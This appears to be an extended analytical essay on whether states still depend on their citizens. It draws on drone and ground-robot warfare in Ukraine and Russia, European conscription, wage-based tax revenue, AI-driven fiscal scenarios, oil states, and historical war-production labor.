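One explanation is that institutions outlast the conditions that produced them. Once everyone can vote, a politician who proposes to take the vote from millions of people has to face them at the next election. The parties, courts and newspapers that have grown up around the vote would also resist. Costa Rica fits this explanation, but other cases do not. Southern states took the vote from most Black citizens after 1890, when the country had no need of a mass army, and Italy and Germany lost their democracies within two decades of the First World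 War. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth, in *Forged Through Fire*, conclude from a history that starts in ancient Athens that democracy fell apart quickly once elites no longer needed citizens to defend them. If they are right, the past fifty years are unusual, and something other than strong institutions may explain them.

Work is the most obvious candidate. Men no longer in the army were in factories and offices, and governments needed them there. Personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue in OECD countries. Workers could also stop the economy. In February 1974, fourteen years after the last British call-up, Prime Minister Edward Heath called an election over a pay dispute with the coal miners. They were about to strike, and their overtime ban had already led the government to put industry on a three-day week. Heath lost office, and the next government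 gave the miners a large raise. When they struck again in 1984, Margaret Thatcher's government had stockpiled coal, and the power stations burned more oil. The miners went back to work after a year, having won nothing. They still had the vote, but they had lost their leverage because the government had found a substitute for their labor.

A third possibility is that people are losing their power slowly. Early signs would be lower top tax rates, wars financed by borrowing, and the decline of American unions, whose share of private-sector workers fell from about a quarter in 1973 to about 6 percent today. *How Has War Shaped American Democracy?* notes that American democracy has declined in quality during more than twenty years of war. But that decline came four decades after the draft ended and has many other possible explanations. Turkey and Russia kept conscription and lost far more of their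 democracy in the same period. A theory of slow loss is also hard to disprove, since its supporters can always say the loss has yet to come.

The record since 1970 is fairly good evidence that a state can stop needing most of its citizens as soldiers, even during a dangerous rivalry, without soon taking away their votes. It doesn't show what happens when the state no longer needs them as workers either. If institutions protected people after 1973, they might do so again, but if the state's need for workers protected them, a technology that replaces both soldiers and workers would remove that protection. The past fifty years fit both explanations, because no great power has yet been able to do without its workers. The miners' defeat in 1985 is a small-scale warning, but other workers were still paying taxes and keeping the country running, and the government had to face them at the next election.

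## How many people a drone war needs: Ukraine and Russia

Most armies that shrank after 1970 never had to fight an enemy of equal strength. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began a long land war between two industrial states, and both have since used drones in large numbers. If machines can already replace large numbers of soldiers, the evidence should appear in this war first.

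### Drones do most of the killing, but the armies are still large

In March 2025 Roman Kostenko, secretary of the defense committee in Ukraine's parliament, told the *New York Times* that drones caused about 70 percent of casualties on both sides. Around the same time Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Nobody has a full count, and drone use has grown since.

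Vladimir Putin put the number of Russian troops in the combat zone at nearly 700,000 in June 2024 and at just over 700,000 two years later. Russia has had to recruit constantly to maintain that number. The Insider's *Russia reports recruiting 1.9 million troops since 2023* (2026) adds up the official figures and gets about 1.87 million recruits since the start of 2023. Including the original invasion force and the men called up in 2022, some 2.5 million people may have served, although this total counts some of them twice.

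In *Russian recruitment slows in November, but costs remain high*, Kluge (2026), an economist at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, uses regional budgets to estimate that Russia signed 30,200 new contracts in November 2026 and 327,000 since January, 12 percent fewer than a year earlier. These estimates are lower than the government's figures. *Putin struggles to replenish huge troop losses* (Cole, 2026) reports that data leaked from Russia's statistics agency show at least 490,000 military deaths. Mediazona, an independent Russian outlet, estimates 6,000 to 8,000 deaths a week in 2026, according to *Армия Путина тает на глазах* (Хартия'97, 2026), an opinion piece on a Belarusian news site. That is 26,000 to 35,000 a month, so deaths alone would offset roughly all new recruitment. The opinion piece concludes that the Russian force has shrunk by 50,000 to 100,000 this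 year, but neither Putin's figures nor those of Ukrainian intelligence clearly show this yet.

Ukraine had 880,000 people under arms in January 2025, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky. That was about 3 percent of the population of Kyiv-controlled territory, not far below the average for great powers at war in the twentieth century. In August 2026 Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Zelensky's office, said that Ukraine had to mobilize at least 30,000 people a month (Farrell, *Ukraine must mobilize at least 30,000 people per month, Budanov says*, 2026). Zelensky gave an official figure of 55,000 dead soldiers in February 2026, with many more missing. OSW, a Warsaw research institute, considers no estimate of Ukrainian deaths reliable, but cites parliamentary data showing 600,000 people with permanent disabilities from combat (*Ukrainian armed forces pin hopes foreign recruits*, 2026).

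Drones now do much of the killing, but both armies are still large. Each side has to replace the people the other side's drones kill and wound.

### Supply and evacuation

A *ground robot* is an uncrewed land vehicle that soldiers drive remotely, though some models can partly steer or aim themselves. Ukraine's ground robots completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* reports 31,769 missions in November, or about one every 80 seconds, and 203,019 for the year through November. The figures come from the defense ministry, which likes to advertise its robots, but units log each mission in the army's battlefield software and specialists check the results, so the steep rise is probably real.

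Trucks can bring supplies only so far before Russian drones spot them. From there, soldiers used to move the load to pickups, then to motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally carry it on foot. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that robots are taking over this last stretch. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, they delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later. The 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment uses them for up to 90 percent of its deliveries, and heavy aerial drones bring almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most exposed positions.

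A robot can carry 200 to 300 kilograms. If a soldier can carry 25 kilograms of supplies on top of weapons and armor, moving 300 tons a month would take 12,000 trips on foot or about 1,200 by robot. A robot typically needs a driver, a mechanic and someone watching the route from an aerial drone, and this crew can run one trip after another from a shelter well behind the front. So robots save labor as well as lives on this task. People still load and unload the robot and drive the trucks that supply it.

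Robots save even more manpower in evacuation, since carrying a stretcher takes about four people, any of whom can become the next casualty. The 3rd Assault Brigade reports that robots now do all its battlefield evacuations. One Ukrainian soldier was stuck near Russian positions for 33 days. The army lost six robots trying to fetch him before a seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometer journey. No commander would have risked seven rescue teams to reach him. But someone still has to get a wounded soldier onto the robot, and medics have to treat him afterwards.

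Russia also uses ground robots for supply. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026, and that the losses forced Russia to put soldiers and armored vehicles back on supply runs (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The number is doubtful, because the Ukrainian General Staff's own tally since 2022 is only 3,213. But if the rest of the claim is true, it shows that an army can need soldiers to carry supplies again when it loses robots faster than factories replace them.

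### Holding ground and attacking

Ground robots rarely fight. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 percent of their tasks are supply and evacuation, and only 2 percent are combat.

Ground robots can hold a position for a while. In 2025 the brigade held one for 45 days with a single robot armed with a machine gun. Tucha (2026), in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*, interviewed Mykola Zinkevych, the officer in charge, who now commands a unit that uses robots only for combat. Such a robot needs no sleep, but its operators have to watch the cameras in shifts, and it needs fresh ammunition and charged batteries. It cannot dig a trench or search a cellar.

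Attacks without infantry began in December 2024, when Ukraine's Khartiia brigade sent ground robots and aerial drones against Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. In 2025 Zinkevych's soldiers used robots to take ground and capture Russian troops. Zinkevych says his unit sends two robots full of explosives to destroy a dugout and the infantry inside, which would otherwise take up to eight soldiers. The unit claims to have saved 6,000 lives, but this counts everyone it did not have to send, many of whom would have survived.

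Reports in early November 2026 described a much larger attempt near Lyman, where Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with no soldiers. Russian drones defeated them, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026). Axe thinks the defeat won't matter much, because Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of these machines and a later attack could succeed. That may be right, but the account of the assault comes from Russian sources, so it is hard to know how close the robots came to succeeding.

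Commanders disagree about how far robots can replace soldiers. The Third Army Corps, which includes the 3rd Assault Brigade, wants robots to replace about a third of its frontline personnel by the end of 2026. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026), which cites Reuters for this goal, notes that it is one corps's goal, not the whole army's. Trenches, rubble and buildings still stop many robots. Khartiia, which carried out the attack near Lyptsi, says its robots' most important job is still supply, which makes them assistants to the infantry.

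### Pilots, mechanics and jamming

Nearly all these machines have a human pilot. A small attack drone usually has a crew of two to four. One person flies it using video goggles, while others navigate, fit the explosives or drive. The pilot flies one drone at a time, and it is destroyed when it explodes. Watling and Reynolds found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's attack drones missed their targets, so a crew might need several flights for each hit.

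Even so, drone crews do a great deal of damage for their numbers. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, has said they make up about 2 percent of the army and cause a third of Russian losses. Brovdi has an interest in giving a high figure, and the crews depend on infantry to keep Russian troops away from them. But his claim would have to be far off for fighting with drone pilots to look labor-intensive.

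Some drones can already steer themselves through the last few hundred meters once the pilot has chosen a target. If software could manage the whole flight, one person could supervise dozens of drones, and armies would need far fewer pilots, though they would still need people to launch and maintain the drones. Large drones need many more people. In 2011 the US Air Force said keeping one Predator in the air for 24 hours took 168 people, including those who analyzed its video.

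Repairing Ukraine's ground robots takes more people than it should because there are so many different models. Ukraine ordered 25,000 robots in the first half of 2026 and is aiming for 50,000 by the end of the year, but they come in about 550 models from 270 manufacturers, according to Griessel (2026), in *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots*. Ivan Halenko, a Ukrainian officer, complains that they have "different nuts and bolts, different motors, different power connectors". A mechanic who can fix one model may be unable to fix another, and often cannot use parts from one to repair the other. This is an ordinary industrial problem, and settling on about ten standard models would largely solve it.

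Both armies also jam each other's radio signals. A robot that loses its link may stop in the open, and its crew then has to abandon it or send someone to fetch it. Crews respond by changing frequencies, guiding drones through optical fiber, which jamming cannot affect, or using satellite links, which makes them dependent on a private company. A jammer can run by itself for hours, but specialists have to find the enemy's frequencies, block them without cutting off their own side's drones, and start again whenever the enemy changes equipment. Automation can speed up this work, but the enemy will be automating it too.

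### Has Ukraine needed fewer soldiers?

Ukraine's monthly robot missions more than tripled between January and August 2026, yet at the end of August Budanov still wanted at least 30,000 new soldiers a month. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that frontline brigades often had only 50 to 60 percent of their intended strength. In some sectors, at most 12 fighters held 5 to 10 kilometers of front, or one for every 400 to 800 meters. Cold War NATO planners would have considered that hopelessly thin. Drones, mines and sensors let Ukraine hold on anyway, so its machines have mostly made up for soldiers it could not find and have not let it send anyone home.

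*Ghost in the Machine*, a 2025 essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that history should lead us to expect this. It says that when two technologically equal states fight for survival, each learns to counter the other's machines, and the war escalates until only large numbers of people can decide it. In the 1950s the United States cut its army and relied on nuclear weapons, but these proved useless in small wars, and by 1961 John F. Kennedy wanted more flexible forces. The essay also lists forecasts about robots, including the British analyst John Bassett's 2017 prediction that the US military would have more combat robots than soldiers by 2025. In 2024 the military still had about 1.3 million people on active duty and far fewer combat robots.

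The war in Ukraine supports the essay's main claim, since both sides have huge numbers of drones and neither has been able to stop recruiting. But the future need for soldiers depends on what uncrewed systems can do, which the essay deliberately leaves aside. Some old forecasts also look more plausible now. In 2014 an American general, Robert Cone, suggested that robots could replace a quarter of US troops by 2030, and a Ukrainian corps now hopes to replace a larger share of its frontline personnel within months.

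### What scarce soldiers won in Ukraine

Ukraine badly needs soldiers, and its machines cannot yet replace them. This gives ordinary Ukrainians some leverage, but it has mostly helped people who are not yet in the army.

Ukraine drafts men between 25 and 60. It lowered the minimum age from 27 in April 2024, and later that year the Biden administration urged it to go down to 18. Zelensky refused. In August 2025 the government even let men aged 18 to 22 leave the country. *Мобілізаційний вік 2026* (Пушкар 2026) reports that no bill to change the age limits was before parliament in November 2026, although Kostenko had said in August that officials were considering a change. The army needed men under 25, and Ukraine's most important donor wanted them drafted. The government probably spared them because it feared public anger and worried about losing a generation that is already very small.

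Soldiers already in the army have had much less success. Ukrainska Pravda's *"No reform, only an illusory six-month reprieve"* (2026) reports that contracts signed before 2022 became open-ended when the invasion began. In 2024 parliament dropped a plan to discharge soldiers after 36 months, because the army said it could not spare them. The shortage of soldiers worked against them in this dispute, because it made the state less willing to let them go.

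In May 2026 Zelensky responded to soldiers' complaints by promising higher pay and phased discharge (Martin, *Ukraine plans army pay hikes, phased discharge*, 2026). The defense ministry offered new contracts in June. Infantry who sign for 14 months earn about 300,000 hryvnias a month on average, fifteen times the base pay (Ukrainian Land Forces, *New Contracts*). Afterwards they get at least six months before the army can call them up again. But even soldiers who had been fighting since 2014 would have to serve longer to earn this break (Meduza, *Ukrainian soldiers are pushing back against a military reform plan*, 2026). Those who refused to sign would stay in until demobilization, which probably means the end of the war.

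*Promised discharge, but no trust* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that only about 8,600 people signed contracts in the first four months, because troops doubted that the army would let them go. This problem is central to Ticchi and Vindigni's model, in which soldiers discount any reward that a ruler could later withhold. The soldiers had good reason for doubt, since the state had already extended their contracts once and Zelensky removed the minister behind the reform, Mykhailo Fedorov, soon after it began. CEPA's *Ukrainian military reform better but not perfect* attributes his removal to a feud with the army's commander. But trust varied between units. Fedorov said in hromadske's *From hope to halt* that about a thousand of the three or four thousand soldiers in one regiment had signed. The regiment's commander thought that much depended on how officers explained the contracts. This fits Levi's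 account, in which people cooperate with officials they trust.

Many Ukrainians have individually avoided or abandoned military service. In January 2026 Fedorov said that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and 2 million men were evading mobilization. The June reform made it easier for absent soldiers to return, and in November the military ombudsman proposed a points system that could let soldiers leave after a year on combat orders. The General Staff, the defense ministry and parliament have yet to decide on it, according to *One year on combat orders could give Ukraine’s mobilized soldiers grounds* (Vivdych, 2026). The government is also increasing the pressure to serve. Tens of thousands of companies are losing the status that shields their staff from the draft, according to *Thousands of Ukrainian workers to lose deferments* (Zoria, 2026).

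The Ukrainian government made its most dramatic concession of the war over corruption. On July 22, 2025, Zelensky signed a law that put two anti-corruption agencies under the prosecutor general's control. Thousands of people protested, many of them too young for the draft, and nine days later parliament restored the agencies' independence. The protesters did not threaten to stop fighting. The European Union, which was funding much of Ukraine's budget, demanded an explanation and held back about 1.5 billion euros, officially because of other unfinished reforms. Since the donors and protesters wanted the same thing, we cannot tell what the protesters would have won alone.

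Martial law has prevented Ukraine from holding elections, but politicians expect to face voters after the war, which also gives them a reason to avoid blame for the draft. Farrell reports that parliament, the defense ministry and Zelensky have all avoided taking public responsibility for reforming it.

### Money in place of a political voice in Russia

Russia is a useful comparison because it has no foreign donors who insist on reforms and no competitive elections. Its government also tries hard not to force ordinary people to fight. In September 2022 Putin called up 300,000 men, and hundreds of thousands of Russians fled the country. York (2026) writes in *Ukraine reveals latest intelligence on Russia's mobilization plans* that Putin has since gone to great lengths to avoid another large call-up because he sees it as a threat to his image as a provider of stability. In August 2026 Ukrainian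 officials claimed that Russia planned to mobilize 600,000 people in 2026 and 2027. Some observers expected the call-up after September's parliamentary elections, but Putin had not ordered one by early December.

So far Putin has paid volunteers instead. The average regional signing bonus reached 1.68 million rubles, or about $20,000, at the start of December, up 31 percent in a year. Kluge expects recruitment to cost more than 1 trillion rubles in 2026. At the current pace of recruitment, that is at least 2.8 million rubles per recruit, but the total is only about 6 percent of what Putin has allocated to the military for 2027. So Russia can probably afford to keep paying volunteers for some time, although some regions have started cutting their bonuses.

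A signing bonus avoids the trust problem that weakened Ukraine's contracts, because the recruit has the money before he fights. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, though, money paid in advance does nothing to make soldiers fight hard, and Russia relies on harsh punishment for that. A promise of later payment is less secure, because a dead soldier's family has nothing left to withhold if the state breaks it. Smart (2026), in *Russia’s Battlefield LOSSES Are Outpacing Contract Recruitment*, reports that on September 24 the Saratov region cut its payment to the families of dead soldiers from about $12,000 to $1,200 and introduced a bonus for recruits with criminal records.

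Russia also looks for people with little bargaining power. It recruits prisoners, and The Insider has found campaigns to sign up students at 83 universities and 24 vocational colleges. It has hired men from Central Asia, Nepal, Cuba and several African countries, and North Korea sent more than 10,000 soldiers in late 2024. Ukraine is seeking foreign recruits too. Foreign soldiers make both governments less dependent on their own citizens' willingness to serve.

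Russians have gained higher pay from the war, and most men have escaped the draft, but nobody has gained a political right. The comparison suggests that military need and fear of unrest are enough to make even an autocrat spend heavily on soldiers. Ukrainians needed existing political institutions, and perhaps foreign donors, to force their government to change a law.

### Why European states are registering young men again

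Since Russia first attacked Ukraine in 2014, several European countries have decided that they cannot recruit enough soldiers without some compulsion. Lithuania brought back conscription in 2015, Sweden in 2018, Latvia in 2024 and Croatia in 2026. Denmark extended its draft to women in 2025.

Germany has chosen something in between. Since January 2026, the law has required every man born in 2008 or later to fill in a questionnaire at 18 about his fitness and willingness to serve. Answering is optional for women. Medical examinations become compulsory for men in 2027. Service remains voluntary, and volunteers earn about 2,600 euros a month. The government wants about 260,000 active soldiers and 200,000 reservists by 2035. It had about 184,000 active soldiers when parliament passed the law.

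German planners want these people in case of a long war against Russia. Defense minister Boris Pistorius said in 2025 that NATO's new targets alone would require 50,000 to 60,000 more active soldiers. Germany is stationing a brigade of about 5,000 in Lithuania. In a war, it would also have to help move as many as 800,000 allied troops across its territory, guard railways and ports, and replace losses at the front. The head of the military medical service has said that hospitals should prepare for around 1,000 wounded soldiers a day.

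These plans are decent evidence that European governments do not expect machines to replace soldiers soon, but weaker evidence about what will be possible in 2035. In Ukraine, machines are already beginning to take over driving, guarding and moving the wounded, and planners usually calculate how many people they need from the units they already have. A reserve is also insurance against the machines failing or running out.

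German politicians have been careful about asking for more. The conservatives in the governing coalition wanted a clearer path to conscription, but the Social Democrats insisted on starting with volunteers, and thousands of school students protested against the law on the day parliament passed it. If too few people volunteer, parliament will have to vote again before it can make anyone serve. Young Germans can therefore still legally refuse to serve, and the government has to offer them good pay or win that vote.

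## Who pays for and builds military power in the age of AI

An army that replaces soldiers with machines still has to buy the machines. In Tilly's account, taxpayers gained a say in government partly because rulers could not pay for wars without them. Rulers could still depend on taxpayers even if hardly anyone had to fight, but not if they could get the money elsewhere, as some governments have done before.

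### Rulers who borrowed instead of taxing

After 1815, private investors in London, and later in Paris and Berlin, lent to governments across Latin America, Asia, North Africa and the poorer parts of Europe. Many of these governments were unstable and had no record of repaying anyone. *Foreign Loans and State Weakening*, by the political scientist Didac Queralt in Broadstreet, explains that investors took the risk because borrowers pledged public property, such as customs houses or state monopolies. If a government stopped paying, the lenders took over the property and ran it until they had recovered their money. In a sample of more than 700 loans issued in London between 1858 and 1914, such pledges lowered the interest that poorer countries paid.

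A ruler who needed to pay for a war could raise taxes, which meant hiring officials and often giving taxpayers a say in how he spent the money. Or he could borrow abroad and leave the debt to a successor. The Ottoman Empire took its first foreign loan in 1854, to fight the Crimean War, and defaulted in the 1870s. From 1881, a body controlled by its European creditors collected the taxes on salt, tobacco and spirits. That body eventually employed more people than the empire's finance ministry.

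In *War, International Finance, and Fiscal Capacity in the Long Run*, Queralt argues that financing war through taxes makes it easier for countries to adopt power-sharing institutions and leaves the state better at taxing long afterwards. Foreign loans have no such lasting effect if the borrower defaults and settles the debt without tax money.

Weak states may have borrowed more and stayed weak for reasons unrelated to the borrowing. Queralt's best answer uses financial crises, which froze lending worldwide, usually for about four years, regardless of how any particular borrower had behaved. Governments that happened to be at war during a freeze had to tax their own people, and their countries became better at collecting taxes, both at the time and in the long run. Power-sharing followed mainly in smaller and richer countries, so the evidence is stronger for gains in tax collection than for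 gains in political rights.

### How much revenue still comes from wages

Rich countries get more of their revenue from wages than from anything else. According to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025), social security contributions made up 25.5 percent of the average member's tax revenue in 2023, personal income tax 23.7 percent, taxes on consumption 31.3 percent and corporate income tax 11.9 percent. People also pay income tax on pensions, dividends and the profits of their own businesses, but in a breakdown of 29 countries by the OECD (2025), employees' pay accounts for 60 to 80 percent of income tax in 15 countries and for more than 80 percent in nine others. If the average is around 70 percent, income tax on employees' pay and social security contributions together bring in roughly 42 percent of all tax revenue. Much of what people pay in consumption taxes also comes out of their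 wages.

The American federal government depends even more on taxes from paychecks. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) puts its receipts from October 2025 to May 2026 at $3,655 billion. Taxes withheld from pay made up $2,506 billion of this, or 69 percent, while corporate income tax made up only 6 percent.

This dependence had not clearly begun to fall by 2024. Taxes on labor helped push tax revenue to a record 34.1 percent of GDP in the average member country that year, according to the OECD (2025). Between 2011 and 2023, the share of income tax revenue that came from employees' pay fell in two-thirds of the 29 countries with data, but tax on that pay grew as a share of GDP in 18 of them.

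### What happens to a budget when wages shrink

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could end this dependence. Governments now have a financial reason to keep people educated, healthy and productive, because productive people pay more tax. If AI systems come to do most of the work, they will also generate most of the taxable income. A government that lives on AI profits would lose little revenue if its people became poorer or less skilled, and it would risk less by taking away their rights. The paper compares such a government to a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on its people's work.

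They do not calculate what this would do to a government's budget, but a simple example illustrates it. Suppose a country has a total income of 300 and a government budget of 100, about the same proportion as in the average OECD country. Wages make up 60 percent of income, roughly the American figure. Taxes on work raise 50, or 28 percent of wages. Taxes on profits and other income from capital raise 20, or 17 percent of that income. Other taxes raise 30, or 10 percent of all income. The table shows what happens as wages shrink while total income and all tax rates stay the same.

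| Wages as a share of income | Taxes on work | Taxes on capital | Other taxes | Total | Capital tax rate that would restore 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 20 | 30 | 100 | 17% |
| 40% | 33 | 30 | 30 | 93 | 20% |
| 20% | 17 | 40 | 30 | 87 | 22% |
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 30 | 80 | 23% |

Even if wages fell to zero, the government would keep four-fifths of its revenue, because the lost wages would go to owners of capital, who also pay tax. If AI also made the economy 25 percent larger, revenue would return to its original level without any new tax. Workers' leverage shrinks much faster than the budget. Before wages fall, a complete refusal to work would cost the government half its revenue. If wages fell to 20 percent of income and the government raised the capital tax to compensate, a refusal would cost it only about a sixth, plus some consumption tax.

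The result depends heavily on who owns the machines. Suppose wages fall to 20 percent of income and all the extra profit goes to foreigners, who neither pay tax nor spend money in the country. Taxes on work bring in 17, taxes on capital stay at 20 and other taxes fall to 18, so the budget drops to 55. A country that mostly rents its AI from abroad would therefore have much less to spend and be nothing like an oil state.

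More careful modeling reaches the same conclusion about ownership and also accounts for the cost of public services. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the European Union's economies if machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in private business and 2.5 percent in public services. Output grows by about 12 percent and wages rise, but a smaller share of income goes to workers. The deficit grows by nearly 1 percent of the economy if health care, education and other services expand as people with higher incomes want more of them, but shrinks by 1.5 percent if governments hold services at their present level. If foreigners own the new capital, however, governments' finances get worse even when services do not grow.

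Bastani and colleagues do not predict which course governments will take. The two courses differ by about 2.5 percent of the economy, which a government could keep for itself or spend on its army if it did not have to provide the services people wanted. Voters are the main reason it cannot do that now.

### Can governments tax AI?

A government cannot make up for shrinking wages by taxing them harder. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, quote a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on work can raise:

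largest labor tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of GDP when capital gets 40 percent of income. When capital gets 80 percent, the maximum is 18 percent, about half of what the average OECD government now collects from all taxes.

Irwin and colleagues propose a *token tax*, a surcharge on the small units of text that AI companies use to measure and bill the use of their models. A 10 percent tax would add 10 cents to each dollar of use. Companies that run data centers would check the token counts, and the money would go to the country where the customer is, so a company could not avoid the tax by moving its servers or reporting its profits elsewhere. The tax would apply only to final customers, so its revenue would still depend on people having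 money to spend.

One simulation suggests that a determined enough government could tax AI profits, though critics reply that a tax would drive AI away. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a tax that discourages the supply of AI lowers output to about 78 percent of its untaxed level and raises 5 to 25 percent less revenue than it would if supply did not react. But revenue keeps rising with the tax rate, and moving servers abroad does not affect a levy on the value of AI services.

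American policy has recently gone the other way. Corporate tax receipts fell by 30 percent in the eight months to May 2026, although corporate income rose, because a 2025 law let companies deduct more of their investment, including spending on servers and chips. By the end of June the decline had narrowed to 24 percent, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). These deductions partly postpone tax, so some of the money may come in later. In the eight months to May, higher customs duties more than made up for the loss, and the share of federal revenue withheld from paychecks stayed at about 69 percent.

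### Do oil states show what would follow?

Gulf monarchies, including Saudi Arabia and Oman, have given their citizens free health care, subsidized housing and well-paid government jobs, but very little say in politics. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments do not need them, which is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. In Qatar, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, so the state has hardly needed its citizens as workers either. It can send the foreigners home if they strike.

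Kuwait shows how oil can change a ruler's bargaining position. Before oil, its rulers depended on money from pearl traders and other merchants, who forced the emir to accept an elected council in 1938. He closed it within months. The political scientist Jill Crystal argues that once oil revenue arrived, the ruling family no longer needed the merchants' money, and the merchants gave up their political demands in return for a share of the wealth.

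But Kuwait shows that a ruler with plenty of money may still want popular support. The emir suspended parliament in 1986. After Iraq invaded in 1990, the ruling family, in exile in Saudi Arabia, promised leading Kuwaitis that it would bring parliament back, and it held elections in 1992. The family had its own money and foreign troops freed the country, so it didn't need taxes or a mass army from its people. But it did need Kuwaitis and their American allies to accept it as the rightful government. In May 2024, when Kuwait faced no invasion, a later emir suspended parliament again.

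Large comparisons of oil states have produced conflicting results on whether oil harms democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries living on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that discovering oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross then argued that both results could be right, because foreign companies kept much of the profit until the 1970s and oil began to hold democracy back only after governments had nationalized it. If so, AI profits would pose the same danger only where they go to the state or the people running it.

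Norway is the usual counterexample, because oil wealth has not harmed its democracy. The country had given all adult men and women the vote by 1913, more than half a century before it found oil in 1969. The state now takes 78 percent of oil companies' profits and puts its oil income into a fund worth about $2 trillion. Governments normally spend about 3 percent of the fund's value a year, which covers roughly a quarter of the budget.

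The Norwegian state still needs its people, however. Employees' pay is the largest source of its income tax revenue, and it has kept taxes on people high while saving much of the oil money. Oil income is also unreliable. Corporate tax revenue fell by 2.2 percent of GDP in 2024, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024*. Norway is good evidence that strong institutions can withstand a large income that doesn't come from taxing people's work. But no democracy has had an income like that which also made most workers unnecessary, so we don't know whether strong institutions would withstand it.

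### Investors are paying for the build-out

During the Second World War, the American government paid for about two-thirds of the country's new factories and industrial equipment. Private companies now pay for most AI infrastructure. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a total of around $650 billion that year, mostly on data centers and chips. The Pentagon's military spending was about $900 billion a year, judging by the Congressional Budget Office's figures for the eight months to May. Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling shares in November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, reported third-quarter sales of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

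Like a foreign loan, private investment in AI lets a state gain military potential without first raising the money from taxpayers. An army can use chips, models and power plants that companies built for office work, and a government might then have to bargain with those companies more than with its voters. But for now, taxpayers still pay for the drones, missiles and ships. Investors also expect a return, which comes from sales to businesses and consumers, many of whom depend on wages. If wages fell sharply, AI companies would have to earn more from the owners of capital, from each other or from governments.

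### When war production needed millions

Money is useful in a war only if someone can turn it into weapons. By mid-1944, about 22 percent of Britain's workforce was in the armed forces and another 33 percent was in civilian war work. American shipyards employed about 1.7 million people at their peak, and the aircraft industry about 2 million. Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan, with up to 42,000 workers, built a heavy bomber roughly every hour.

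These workers had leverage. In 1915 landlords in Glasgow raised rents as people crowded into the city for munitions work. Some 20,000 tenants, led mainly by women, refused to pay the increases, and shipyard and munitions workers threatened to strike in support. Within weeks the government froze rents across the country. In January 1942, when striking was illegal in Britain, the authorities prosecuted about a thousand coal miners for striking at Betteshanger in Kent. Three of their leaders were jailed and the others were fined, but the miners stayed out and nearly all refused to pay. The government needed their coal and had no practical way to imprison a thousand miners, so it released the leaders, and the miners won most of their pay claim.

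About half a million American coal miners struck in 1943. President Roosevelt seized the mines, and Congress, over his veto, made it a crime to encourage strikes in plants the government had seized. The miners still won pay for the time they spent traveling underground. Gains like these were mostly in pay and rent, and they came in countries that already had unions. In Berlin in January 1918, several hundred thousand munitions workers struck for peace, food and equal suffrage in Prussia. The army put factories under military control and sent thousands of strikers to the front. By 1944 Nazi Germany was using more than 7 million foreign workers and prisoners of war, most of whom were forced to work, which made it less dependent on its own people.

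### Who makes chips, ships and drones today

Modern military production still takes a lot of people, but they work in very different numbers from one industry to another.

Making the most advanced chips takes few workers. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of these chips with fewer than 100,000 employees, but they are hard to replace. In 2023 the company delayed its first Arizona factory because it could not find enough workers who knew how to install the equipment, and it flew in technicians from Taiwan. The American chip industry's trade association expects 67,000 technical jobs to go unfilled by 2030.

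A data center needs thousands of workers during construction and usually a few hundred at most once it is running. Construction workers are scarce. Associated Builders and Contractors, an American trade group, estimated that the construction industry needed to attract 349,000 more workers in 2026. Data centers also compete with everyone else for electricians. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and needs some 80,000 new ones a year, mainly to replace those who leave the trade. Transformers are also scarce, and making them takes skilled workers who wind the copper coils partly by hand.

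Shipyards may have the worst shortage of workers. American yards employ around 150,000 people, less than a tenth of the wartime peak. The navy wants two new attack submarines a year but has been getting a little over one. It says submarine builders and their suppliers must hire about 140,000 people over a decade. Today's robots are bad at welding inside a submarine's hull, where the work is cramped and irregular.

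Russia is the best current example of the labor a long war requires. Its officials say the arms industry employs about 3.8 million people and added some 520,000 jobs in the first two years of the invasion. Arms plants had to raise wages sharply to attract workers. Russia also looks for workers, as it does for soldiers, among people with little bargaining power. Its largest drone factory, at Alabuga in Tatarstan, has employed teenage students and recruited young women from Africa, some of whom told the Associated Press that recruiters had misled them about the work.

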